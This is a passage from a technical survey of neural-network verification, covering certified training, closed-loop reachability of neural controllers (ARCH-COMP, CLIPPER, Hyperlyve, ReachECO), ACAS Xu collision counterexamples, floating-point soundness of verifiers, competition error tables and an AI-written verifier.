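The drawback is that splits that prove a property on one box may be useless on another, whereas the hint in G_P removed hundreds of alarms at once. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) tries to carry over some of the work by reusing combinations of unit states that earlier searches ruled out.

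An "unknown" result also doesn't necessarily mean that the network computes an unusual function. Li and Nguyen's ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that stable units become unstable. The new network gives the same output for every input, but its properties are harder to prove. One of the 2026 benchmarks mixes original networks with ones rewritten by ReluSplitter. PyRAT solved 78 percent of its problems, and SuperSimple solved 43 percent.

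### Training the network for the verifier

The same function can be easy or hard to verify depending on the network that implements it, so it makes sense to look for an easily verified network from the start. Engineers can change a neural network to suit the verification tool, whereas Astrée's developers had to adapt their analyzer to programs they could not change.

Ordinary training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce a loss $L(\theta; x, y)$, which measures the error on an example $x$ with correct answer $y$. Certified training reduces an upper bound on the worst loss in a whole box around the example:

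$$\overline{L}_\varepsilon(\theta; x, y) \;\ge\; \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta; x', y).$$

The norm in this formula means that each input value may change by up to $\varepsilon$, so the allowed inputs form a box. The training program computes a bound on the loss by passing this box through the network. If the bound is small enough, the network gives the correct answer for every input in the box. Training thus pushes the weights toward values that give tight bounds, which ordinary training does not reward.

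Training with plain intervals has consistently given better results than training with tighter relaxations, even though tighter bounds should make better training targets. The leading methods still build on intervals. Jovanović and others, cited by Baader and colleagues, explain that small adjustments to the weights work well only if the bound changes smoothly and not too strongly in response, and that among the common relaxations only intervals meet both conditions. However, intervals restrict the weights severely, and the networks make more mistakes on ordinary inputs.

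Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no change within the radius $\varepsilon$ alters the class. The gap between certified and ordinary accuracy is best known for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes. In 2021 Mirman and colleagues put the best certified accuracy on it at 60.5 percent, compared with more than 95 percent accuracy for ordinary networks.

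For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen trained six networks with a recent method that combines the interval bound with ordinary training on deliberately altered images. Kaulen then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. At a radius of 8/255, each color value may change by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. TinyImageNet has larger photos in 200 classes.

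| Images and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

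At the larger CIFAR-10 radius, the normal network misclassifies more than 40% of unaltered images, and the verifier can certify little more than a third of the images. Verification also still took a lot of computing after certified training. Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 timed out, and these alone used about 35 days of computing time.

The timeouts make it hard to compare networks. At radius 2/255, the wide network has a lower certified accuracy than the normal one, but the verifier timed out on 14.3 percent of images for the wide network and only 6.6 percent for the normal one. If every unfinished check had succeeded, certified accuracy would be 74.6 percent for the wide network and 72.6 percent for the normal one, so these results don't show which is more robust.

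More elaborate training may not help much at the larger radii. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) reports that progress there has stalled and that the oldest methods, when carefully tuned, do much better than earlier papers suggested. It recommends training networks that are quick to verify rather than raising time limits further to prove a few more cases. The theorem of Mirman and colleagues may explain part of the stagnation, since it limits how well any network can do on an interval target. The theorem does not directly limit certified accuracy, because the final check uses a verifier with tighter bounds and splitting.

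These tradeoffs come from image classifiers with thousands of inputs and may not apply to controllers with few. The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs each, and verifiers settled all 186 problems although nobody had trained the networks for verification. Controllers that steer by camera are more like the image classifiers. One benchmark in the competition tests a camera-based network that keeps an aircraft on the center line of a taxiway. To make verification tractable, the benchmark's designers put a second network in front of the controller to generate the camera image from four numbers: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading, and two representing variations in the scene. The three leading tools solved all 60 problems, but their proofs cover only the images that the second network can generate.

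## How well can a neural controller be bounded in its control loop?

Even exact bounds on a network's output can be useless for proving that its control loop is safe. Take a plant (the control engineer's word for the physical system) with a single state variable $x$. On each step it adds the control input $u$ to the state:

$$x' = x + u.$$

The controller is a ReLU network with two hidden units,

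$$u = -0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x),$$

which always equals $-0.5x$. Each step therefore halves the state. If $x$ starts in $[-1,1]$, it is in $[-0.5,0.5]$ after one step and within about 0.001 of zero after ten.

Now suppose one tool bounds the network and a second tool bounds the plant. The exact range of $u$ on $[-1,1]$ is $[-0.5,0.5]$, and no verifier can improve on that. The second tool receives only this range, so it has to add the two intervals:

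$$[-1,1] + [-0.5,0.5] = [-1.5,1.5].$$

The computed bounds grow by half on every step and reach ±57.7 after ten steps because of dependency loss between the network and the plant. For example, a next state of −1.5 would require $x=-1$ and $u=-0.5$, but the network outputs +0.5 at $x=-1$.

Everett, Habibi and How (2021), in *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, point out that a controller would hardly ever apply both of its extremes in every state. Their remedy is to keep the linear bounds of $u$ as functions of $x$ and insert them into the plant's equation before computing any range. In the example, take the usual upper line for each ReLU and a lower line of slope 1/2. Then

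$$-0.5x - 0.25 \;\le\; u \;\le\; -0.5x + 0.25,$$

and adding $x$ gives

$$0.5x - 0.25 \;\le\; x+u \;\le\; 0.5x + 0.25.$$

The next state is therefore in $[-0.75,0.75]$. The same calculation on a smaller interval $[-r,r]$ gives $[-0.75r,0.75r]$, which proves that the state shrinks toward zero.

The slope of the lower lines matters in an unexpected way:

| Slope of lower lines | Bounds on $u$ alone | Bounds on $x+u$ |
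|---|---|---|
| 0 | $[-0.5,0.5]$ | $[-1,1]$ |
| 1/2 | $[-0.75,0.75]$ | $[-0.75,0.75]$ |
| 1 | $[-1,1]$ | $[-0.5,0.5]$ |

Here, the slope that gives the exact range of the network's output gives the worst result for the loop, so a verifier that adjusts its slopes to tighten the bounds on that output would choose the wrong slope for the loop. The slope that gives the exact result for the loop is the worst one for the network alone.

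Splitting can make up for the lost relation. If the tools cut $[-1,1]$ into four equal pieces and analyze each separately, simple interval addition also gives $[-0.75,0.75]$. But a plant with 12 state variables would need about 17 million boxes if each variable needed four pieces.

### Combining the network with the plant

Bounding the controller and the plant separately takes little computation and works with almost any network and any plant. Its weakness, according to Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023) in *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops*, is that it treats the controller as an adversary, free to choose the worst output in its range. Their method still stores only an interval for each state variable, but it uses local linear bounds on the network to capture the main interaction with the plant. They ran it on a platoon of vehicles with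 up to 200 state variables.

Everett and colleagues considered only plants with linear equations, for which each bound on the next state is the solution of a small linear program. Their bounds are looser than those of an earlier method based on semidefinite programming, a kind of optimization that takes more computation. But their method is so much faster that they could also split the starting set. With splitting, their bounds had a tenth of the earlier method's excess and took half as long to compute.

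Most physical systems change continuously and nonlinearly, while the controller reads the state at regular intervals, say every 0.1 seconds, and holds its output constant in between. A verification tool must therefore bound the network's output at each reading and then bound the plant's possible states until the next one. Joint propagation carries formulas through both stages. With Taylor models, for instance, the tool can substitute the polynomial for the state into the network's linear bounds. The control input is then a formula in the same unknown starting values as the state, which preserves the relation between the two.

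Polynomial zonotopes serve a similar purpose. An ordinary zonotope multiplies its generators by factors $\xi_i$, and a polynomial zonotope also allows products and powers of these factors. The points $\xi_1 g_1 + \xi_1^2 g_2$, for example, trace a piece of a parabola, so the set can represent the curvature that a nonlinear plant introduces.

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents CLIPPER, which extends branch and bound from the network to the whole control loop. CLIPPER copies the controller and the plant once for each time step and chains the copies into one graph, which resembles a very deep network. It computes lower and upper bounds on the plant's nonlinear parts over a grid of points and encloses those bounds between two linear functions. It can then push linear bounds backward through every time step to the starting state, as a verifier does through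 the layers of a network.

If the bounds are too loose, CLIPPER splits either a unit in one copy of the controller or the range of a state variable at some step. Splitting a state range in the middle of a run has no equivalent in the analysis of a network alone. Each half needs new bounds for all later steps, but these are tighter because they cover fewer states. With 96 pieces on two benchmarks, splitting intermediate states as well as starting states made the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting starting states alone, and took 15 to 25 percent longer.

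### ARCH-COMP

The counterpart of VNN-COMP for control loops is a category of ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition that does not rank its entrants. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the category's eighth round, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes for both the network and the plant. CROWN-Reach combines linear bounds on the network with Taylor models of the plant. JuliaReach encloses the network's values in zonotopes and also uses Taylor models for the plant. The fourth tool, immrax, is a successor to the interval method of Jafarpour and colleagues.

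| Benchmark | State variables | Time covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 s | proofs from all four tools |
| Cart with rotating arm | 4 | 5 or 20 s | proofs for all three controllers |
| Unicycle | 4 | 10 s | proofs from three tools |
| Vertical collision avoidance | 3, plus last advisory | 10 s | proofs for slow descents, violations for fast ones |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 1 s | proofs from three tools |
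| Double pendulum | 4 | 0.4 or 1 s | proof for one controller, violation for the other |
| Airplane | 12 | 2 s | violation |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 s | proofs from three tools |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | proofs from two tools |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | no proof |
| Navigation | 4 | 6 s | proofs for both controllers |
| Cart with pole | 4 | 10 s | proof only for a smaller starting set |

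These time spans are short compared with the ten-hour flights that Astrée's invariants cover.

The tools differed widely on the quadrotor. CORA needed 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 1,024 boxes and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach could prove the property only for a starting set 100 times narrower in each of six variables.

In the docking benchmark, a spacecraft must obey a speed limit that falls as it approaches its target. Simulated runs look stable, but the set of states CORA computes as reachable grows too large to be useful. JuliaReach produced a proof with the range of starting speeds halved in both directions. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the benchmark's difficulty to the nonlinear speed limit, but the growth of CORA's set suggests that loose bounds on the motion also contribute.

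The cart and pole is difficult because it involves so many control steps. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a ten-second run has 500 steps, and each one loosens the bounds a little. CORA found a proof after shrinking the starting set to 40 percent of its width in each of four dimensions, which leaves under 3 percent of the volume.

Training a controller to be easier to verify also helps when the verification covers the whole control loop. The navigation benchmark, in which a robot must reach a goal without hitting an obstacle, includes two controllers of the same size. One was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and the other was trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. The verifier CORA took 412 seconds to prove the property for the ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds for the set-trained one. JuliaReach and immrax proved it only for the set-trained controller.

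The field has moved slowly in the past year. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) lists the same 12 benchmarks and five tools, made up of four returning tools and NNV. Sasaki and colleagues found that the returning tools reached essentially the same verdicts as before. The most notable change was that JuliaReach got faster, for example cutting its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

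### CLIPPER on the 2025 benchmarks

Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 problems from the 2025 suite, after replacing each plant's continuous motion with straight-line steps. Four of the properties were false in this version, and for those the researchers measured only how quickly and tightly each tool computed the reachable set. CLIPPER handled 10 of the 12 problems, proving six of the eight true properties. CORA handled eight problems, immrax seven, and the other three tools four each. No tool succeeded on the quadrotor or the docking problem.

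CLIPPER's speedup is largest over earlier tools that also reason about the network and plant together but encode both as one mixed-integer optimization problem. On the unicycle, two such tools took 66 minutes and 4.5 hours, while CLIPPER took 79 seconds. CORA took only 13 seconds. CLIPPER stores each reachable set as an axis-aligned box, which overestimates the set when it rotates (the wrapping effect). Akinwande and colleagues think this is why CORA was faster on the unicycle and navigation problems. On the 12-variable airplane, CLIPPER computed the reachable sets in 15 seconds, while CORA produced no usable result.

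These comparisons do not carry over directly to the original benchmarks. CORA and CROWN-Reach both have proofs for the quadrotor in continuous time, and ARCH-COMP tools proved that three of the four false properties hold for the continuous systems. One of these requires the single pendulum to swing into a safe range within half a second and stay there until the end of the first second. This holds when the controller updates its output every 0.05 seconds and the pendulum moves continuously. It fails when the pendulum moves in straight-line steps, and immrax also found a violation because it models the controller as updating continuously. A proof about a control loop therefore depends on timing details that do not matter in a proof about a network alone.

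### Proofs without a time limit

Astrée's ellipse bounds a digital filter for any number of passes because each pass maps the ellipse into itself. Control engineers have a general version of the idea, the Lyapunov function. For a plant and controller that together move according to $\dot{x} = f(x)$ and should come to rest at $x=0$, it is a function $V$ with

$$V(0)=0, \qquad V(x)>0 \ \text{ and }\ \nabla V(x)\cdot f(x) < 0 \ \text{ for } x \neq 0.$$

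The last condition means that $V$ decreases along every motion, so a state that starts inside the region $V \le k$ can never leave it, provided the conditions hold throughout that region. With the input set to zero, the filter's quantity $Q$ is a Lyapunov function for a loop with discrete steps, since each pass multiplies it by $b$, which is less than 1. For the loop $x'=x+u$, $|x|$ also works as a Lyapunov function, because each step halves it.

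The absolute value is a small ReLU network, and researchers now train larger networks to serve as Lyapunov functions when nobody can derive one by hand. Training enforces the Lyapunov conditions only at sampled states, so a verifier must check all the others. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hyperlyve* that this check is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks. One state that violates the conditions refutes a candidate, but every known method of confirming that a candidate is valid can take exponential time.

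Hyperlyve lists all the regions on which a ReLU network is linear. There are finitely many, and listing them takes a great deal of computation in general but is feasible for a small network with few inputs. On each region $V$ is smallest at a corner, so checking the corners is enough to show that $V$ is positive. The slope of $V$ is also constant on each region, so only $f$ is nonlinear when branch and bound checks that $V$ decreases. Each region that fails yields a counterexample for the next round of training, and training repeats until no region fails.

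With this method, Yarbrough and colleagues took 11 seconds to prove stability for a pendulum under a neural controller with 12 hidden units, using a Lyapunov function with 16 hidden units and 37 regions. For a two-joint robot arm with four state variables and a controller of four 64-unit layers, the proof took 53 minutes and 3,010 regions for joint angles within 22.5 degrees of rest. Checking the arm's final Lyapunov function took 143 seconds, whereas α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, the two leading tools of VNN-COMP 2026, both failed to finish within the one-hour limit. The team's largest system, an epidemic model, has ten state variables but no neural controller.

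The ellipse in Astrée also allows for an arbitrary new input on every pass. Hyperlyve's systems have no outside input, so its proofs do not cover wind or sensor noise.

A barrier certificate is a weaker kind of invariant, for systems that must stay safe but need not come to rest. The function is at most zero on all starting states and positive on all unsafe ones, and a condition on its slope prevents the system from crossing from one side to the other. Researchers have trained networks for this purpose too, but Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) observe in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* that nobody had verified such certificates for continuous-time systems beyond simple linear controllers.

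Teuber and colleagues instead take the invariant from existing control theory. One of their examples is a car that approaches another car driving at constant speed. Let $p$ be the gap, $v$ the speed at which it closes and $B$ the strongest braking. Braking now can prevent a collision exactly when

$$p > \frac{v^2}{2B}.$$

At a closing speed of 20 meters per second and braking of 5 meters per second squared, the car needs more than 40 meters to avoid a collision. A controller that always keeps enough distance to brake is safe on a trip of any length. It may always brake fully, and it may choose another acceleration if the car can still avoid a collision after the next decision. An engineer can use a theorem prover to prove that this set of permitted choices, called a control envelope, is safe without analyzing any network.

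It remains to prove that the network chooses a permitted acceleration in every state that satisfies the invariant. This proof concerns a single pass through the network, so bounds cannot grow over repeated steps. However, the formula contains $v^2$, and most network verifiers accept only linear constraints. Teuber and colleagues therefore wrote a tool that breaks such a problem into linear ones and checks possible counterexamples exactly.

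As with Astrée's filters, the proof relies on an older theory, but this one describes the plant instead of the code. The method therefore works only for plants whose safe states somebody has already characterized.

### Repairing a controller after a failed proof

When a proof fails, engineers usually retrain the network, which can change its behavior everywhere and cause new failures. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) describes ReachECO, which changes only the decisions that block the proof. It works on controllers that divide the state space into cells and take one fixed action in each, which makes them easy to bound. Training can produce such a controller as a digital circuit.

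ReachECO computes the reachable cells step by step. If an action could lead to an unsafe state, it searches for another action that keeps the system safe. Often none exists because the mistake came earlier, as when a car is already going too fast to stop. In that case, ReachECO goes back one step and looks for a safe sequence that is one step longer. Since the controller can take only one action in each cell, a constraint solver combines all the repairs and tries to stay close to the original behavior.

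Kresse and colleagues repaired five cruise controllers for the two-car problem. For all five, the set of reachable states stopped growing, so it is an invariant and the proof has no time limit. The repairs also raised the average reward, which training had tried to maximize, from 2,434 to 3,861. With the braking condition as prior knowledge, repair and proof took about 2 seconds and the repair changed 8 percent of the controller's behavior, compared with 25 seconds and 97 percent for an alternative that retrained the same kind of controller on its failures.

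Prior knowledge about hopeless states greatly shortens ReachECO's search. In a version with smaller starting gaps, ReachECO took 3 seconds on average when it was given the braking condition, and 163 seconds when it neither received nor collected any information about hopeless states.

In another experiment, a simulated car showed no unsafe behavior in 1,000 runs, but the proof failed at the third step. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the proof then succeeded. Kresse and colleagues cannot tell whether the original controller had a rare fault or the bounds were too loose. Airbus had to answer that question for every alarm because it would not change its programs to suit the analyzer. For a learned controller, changing a few decisions that simulations almost never reach may take less work than finding out which explanation is right.

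ReachECO also certified three docking controllers, but these were its own type of controller, not the ordinary network used in the ARCH-COMP benchmark, so that benchmark remains unsolved. The method still has to search many steps ahead on long problems, and Kresse and colleagues tested it only on systems with few state variables.

### Collisions under ACAS Xu networks

Bak and Tran set out to prove that the 45 ACAS Xu networks prevent collisions throughout their operating range. To make the task as easy as they reasonably could, they assumed that the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows every advisory exactly and immediately, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed.

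Bak and Tran worked backward from collisions. While one advisory is in force, the aircraft's equations of motion are linear and reversible, so a program can compute exactly which states lead to a given set one second later. To find which of those states produce the required advisory, they changed the controller to round its inputs to a grid, for example in steps of 500 feet and 1.5 degrees, and ran the network at every relevant grid point. A path that leads from a collision back to a state outside the system's range of 60,760 feet is a counterexample for the rounded system. They then replayed the counterexample with the original networks.

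The first counterexamples appeared within a minute, and the original networks also failed on them. In one, a fast intruder comes into range and the network commands a turn at once, but the aircraft is too slow to get out of the way. In a more worrying one, the aircraft is already moving away from the path of an intruder behind it, and the network turns it back into that path. In a third, the network switches from a weak left to a strong right turn seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Bak and Tran suspect this jump in the input caused the failure.

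Random simulation would have missed the extreme cases. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters between aircraft at the same altitude, and another 100 batches with changing vertical separation. The same-altitude batches averaged 17 collisions each, and the others averaged 0.07. In the collisions with changing separation, the controlled aircraft never flew faster than 343 feet per second, but the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second.

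When Bak and Tran limited the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, they proved the system with rounded inputs safe in 32 minutes. The proof applies only if the controller keeps rounding its inputs. As they note, rounding makes the network behave like a large lookup table, which is what the network was meant to replace.

The result concerns networks compressed from an early prototype, and the experiments do not show whether the fault lies in the compression or the original table. They do show that the standard open-loop properties fall well short of guaranteeing collision avoidance.

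Later work has focused on VerticalCAS, a simpler system with nine small networks that advise a pilot to climb or descend. Christensen and colleagues describe it as an open-source proof of concept inspired by early ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X for piloted aircraft. Teuber and colleagues proved VerticalCAS safe over an unlimited time horizon in some scenarios and listed all the regions with counterexamples in others.

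In the ARCH-COMP version, the aircraft descends toward an intruder about 130 feet below and must stay at least 100 feet above it for ten seconds. CORA and CROWN-Reach proved that it does so when descending at 19.5 feet per second, even if the pilot always chooses the worst acceleration that the advisory permits. At 28.5 feet per second, they found violations that no network could have prevented. Even if the pilot immediately accelerates upward at the benchmark's maximum, a third of gravity, the aircraft comes within 98 feet of the intruder's altitude after two seconds.

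### How large the controllers are

The controllers in ARCH-COMP 2026 have at most 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. Judging by layer sizes, the quadrotor's network has about 9,300 parameters, and the docking network, for which no tool found a proof, has about 68,000. VNN-COMP 2026 included far larger networks, but a verifier passes through each of those only once.

Akinwande and colleagues say that current tools cannot yet handle the network sizes and nonlinear motion found in applications of neural controllers such as racing drones, self-driving cars and walking robots. Yarbrough and colleagues note that control loops now also contain vision models and foundation models (large general-purpose networks trained on broad data).

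Bak and Tran's method works for a network of any size or type because it only has to run the network at grid points. The computation it needs grows with the number of grid points, which multiplies with every additional input, so the method is infeasible for controllers that steer using camera images.

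## Does a proof about a network hold for the network that runs?

Astrée's proofs cover the arithmetic that the flight computer performs, including its rounding. The allowances that Blanchet and colleagues add to each expression cover the program's rounding. Astrée also uses floating-point numbers to compute its bounds, so it rounds each lower bound down and each upper bound up. Its own rounding can therefore make an interval too wide but never too narrow.

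Rounding outward can stop Astrée from confirming a true invariant. Suppose X starts in $[0,1]$ and a loop repeatedly assigns X = 0.9X + 0.1. A value of 1 gives exactly 1 again, so $[0,1]$ is an invariant. But Astrée may compute an upper bound slightly above 1, and then the check fails and the search continues. Blanchet and colleagues therefore enlarge each new bound slightly during the search. If the bound is 1.001, the next pass gives 1.0009, which leaves enough room for rounding that the check succeeds.

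The error allowances are correct only if the computer rounds in a known way. Blanchet and colleagues rely on IEEE 754, the standard that defines how floating-point operations round, and the compiler has to follow it too. Some processors can compute A + B × C in a single instruction, but the compiler must not use it because the result may differ slightly from that of a separate multiplication and addition.

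Many network verifiers prove properties of a network that computes with real numbers, but no deployed network does.

### A sum that depends on its order

In exact arithmetic, the order of a sum doesn't matter. Double-precision numbers can represent every integer up to $2^{53}$, but the next number after that is $2^{53}+2$. Therefore

$$(2^{53}+1)-2^{53}=0, \qquad (2^{53}-2^{53})+1=1.$$

In the first sum, $2^{53}+1$ falls halfway between two representable numbers, and the usual rule rounds it down to $2^{53}$. The result also depends on the precision. With $2^{24}$ in place of $2^{53}$, the same sum gives 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision.

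A unit in a neural network may add up hundreds of products, in an order that depends on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs the computer processes together. The order can also change from one run to the next on the same machine, because parallel processors don't always finish their shares of a sum in the same order. ONNX, the file format that verifiers usually read, does not specify the order.

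*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the result of exact arithmetic. It is practically sound if they contain every result that the deployed network can produce. Most verifiers that take care with rounding aim only for theoretical soundness.

For the three-term sum, a verifier that uses intervals and the second order gets $[1,1]$ and proves that the sum is at least 1, but a computer that uses the first order outputs 0. Exact arithmetic in the verifier would not help, since it also gives 1. If the verifier instead uses the first order and rounds outward, it gets $[2^{53},\,2^{53}+2]$ after the addition and $[0,2]$ after the subtraction, which contains both 0 and 1.

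Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds are practically sound if the verifier follows the order of operations, precision and rounding of a deterministic deployed program. If the deployed program could use any order, the bounds can miss a real output for some inputs and some choices of the verifier's order. The verifier could search for the order that gives the most extreme result, but they suspect that this problem is NP-hard. They also show that simple rules, such as adding the largest numbers first, don't always find that order.

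### Networks that behave differently on different machines

To test verifiers, the team altered a classifier of handwritten digits so that it works normally in some computing environments and gives wrong answers in others. One test depended on precision and three on the order in which numbers were added. In the precision test, the same network classified 98.11 percent of images correctly at one precision and 0.11 percent at the other. One of the order-dependent networks switched between these two accuracies when the batch size changed from 1 to 10 images.

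The team then ran eight verifiers in ten configurations on 100 images. All ten configurations failed the precision test and the hardest order test, so they certified images that the network could misclassify in another environment. All ten passed the easiest order test and four passed the middle one, which Szász and colleagues attribute to luck.

The hardest order test is somewhat artificial, because the network behaved normally in all eight environments Szász and colleagues tried. They argue that nobody can list every order a complex environment might use, so a sound verifier has to allow for all of them. This objection doesn't apply to the precision test, where the network did give wrong answers.

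### Rounding in ordinary networks

An engineer who trains a network in good faith would not build in such behavior. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested both unmodified and deliberately altered networks. The certification method in this work uses a Lipschitz constant $L$, which limits how fast the margin $m$ between the top score and another score can change with the input. The top class cannot change within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the input $x$ if, for every other class,

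$$m(x) > L\varepsilon.$$

For example, if $L$ is 5 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.3, the margin can fall by at most 1.5, so a margin of 2 is enough.

Tobler and colleagues had written and formally verified a certifier that performs this check with exact fractions. Murray still found false certificates for all three of the certifier's original image classifiers. These involved image changes of about $4\times10^{-8}$ to $2\times10^{-6}$, which are far too small to matter in practice. A search around ordinary test images at the usual radii of 0.141 to 0.3 found none.

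Murray then altered the networks by adding large constants that nearly cancel in exact arithmetic. Their accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, but rounding affected the digit classifier's output about a million times as much. The certifier's calculation hardly changed, and it still certified 9,549 of 10,000 digit images. At least 24 of those certificates were false. For the other two altered networks, the numbers were 204 and 370, or 2.5 and 7.9 percent of the certificates.

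The result on unmodified networks is reassuring, and it is the more relevant one for a manufacturer that trains its own networks. But a certifier that assumes exact arithmetic cannot distinguish unmodified networks from modified ones. A larger $L$ wouldn't fix this, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount no matter how close two inputs are.

Murray's certifier computes a separate bound on the effect of rounding and requires the margin to cover that bound too. It takes milliseconds per input. The extra requirement lowers certified accuracy only slightly except on CIFAR-10, where measurements on a high-precision copy of the network recover most of the loss. The method covers networks with simple layers and activation functions, such as ReLU, that add no rounding. ERAN, the only comparable public tool, lost most of its single-precision certificates on most of the networks because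 it allowed so much for its own rounding.

Rounding matters most for a learned policy when two actions have nearly equal scores, because a tiny error can then change which one the policy chooses. A sound proof about the closed loop therefore has to allow for both actions.

### Verifying the network as C code

Engineers could also write the network as a C program and check it with a general software verifier, which accounts for machine arithmetic as Astrée does. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) introduces NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of test problems for this purpose.

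The activation function SoftSign computes $x/(|x|+1)$, which in exact arithmetic never decreases as $x$ increases. In single precision, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but an input of about 15.000003 gives about 0.9374999. Adding 1 to the larger input rounds the denominator up, which makes the quotient slightly too small. A verifier that assumes exact arithmetic would not detect this decrease.

The benchmark has 912 problems, from single activation functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. Manino and colleagues know the right answer to each, for example because they built the problem to have that answer or tested every possible input. They ran eight software verifiers with the settings their developers had chosen for the 2024 round of SV-COMP, a yearly competition for such tools.

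On average, the verifiers gave a correct verdict on 11 percent of the problems, a wrong one on 3 percent, and none on the rest. About one verdict in five was therefore wrong, although the verifiers differed greatly. They could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. Many also lacked full support for the standard C mathematics library, but giving them explicit code for functions such as the hyperbolic tangent made little difference.

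These results may improve now that the tools' developers have the problems to work on. Most of the tools did much better between 2023 and 2024, after a smaller first version of NeuroCodeBench was released, and NeuroCodeBench 2.0 has been part of SV-COMP since 2026. For now, the tools that model machine arithmetic can't handle whole networks reliably, and most of the tools that can handle them don't model that arithmetic. PyRAT is a partial exception. Its makers say it is sound for floating-point arithmetic on ordinary processors, but they entered it in VNN-COMP 2026 on a machine with a graphics processor.

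### Wrong verdicts in the competition

Verifiers can also have ordinary bugs. In the main track of VNN-COMP 2026, Ladner and colleagues recorded the following numbers of incorrect results, which include claimed violations without a valid counterexample:

| Tool | Solved | Incorrect result or missing counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 254 | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 |
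| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 |
| ACT | 1,558 | 10 |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 |

A high number can reflect invalid counterexamples rather than false proofs. Agate's developer attributes its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that writes them out. Such a bug would be a nuisance in certification but not a danger, because running the network on the supposed counterexample exposes the mistake. A false proof is much harder to detect. The published totals do not separate the two, so NeuralSAT's 94 entries could be mostly either.

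The table probably also misses some false proofs. The organizers usually don't know the right answer, so they accept a claimed proof unless another tool submits a valid counterexample. One tool, SobolBox, searches for a network's most extreme outputs and reports a property as proved if the outputs it finds don't violate it. The competition credited it with 204 proofs under this rule, although its developer calls such results "high-confidence but unsound."

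Rounding also makes counterexamples hard to judge. In earlier years, the organizers accepted counterexamples that missed the stated limits by no more than a small tolerance. Suppose a property requires the output to stay below 1, and the output's true maximum is 0.99995. The property holds, but with a tolerance of 0.0001, the organizers could have counted both a proof of it and a counterexample to it as correct.

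In 2026, the organizers required a counterexample's input to satisfy its limits exactly. They ran the network on that input with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for executing networks, on an ordinary processor. If the output violated the property exactly, the counterexample was valid and could penalize a tool that had claimed a proof. If the output fell short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still received full points, but its result could not count against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference run rounds too, so a different program or processor might change the decision in borderline cases.

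### A verifier written by AI

The table of incorrect results includes several tools that researchers developed over years, but not Vibecheck, the runner-up, which Claude Code wrote mostly with the Opus 4.8 model. AI authorship alone is therefore a poor reason to distrust a verifier.

Vibecheck's clean record is still weak evidence of soundness, for the same reason that SobolBox's 204 proofs are. Nobody has independently checked all of its proofs. A certification engineer would also want to know who understands the code well enough to explain why it is sound, and who can maintain it for as long as the airplane is in service.

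AI-written verifiers take little work to write, which could make it practical to run several on every problem and compare the results. This would catch many bugs that affect only one tool, but not errors that the tools share. Vibecheck uses published methods that other verifiers also use, and tools written by the same AI model might contain the same mistakes.

Murray also used AI throughout, including to develop the formal proofs. Who wrote the code matters less than whether someone can check the result. The proof assistant Rocq checked every step of the proofs, so Murray had to audit only the definitions, the assumptions and the final theorems. The certifier that produces the actual results is a separate Python program, also written with AI, and has no such proof.

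### Problems with known answers

One way to find bugs in verifiers is to give them problems with known answers. Many benchmarks are unsuited to this because their designers remove the cases in which a simple search finds a counterexample. Without a known counterexample, nobody can show that a claimed proof is false.

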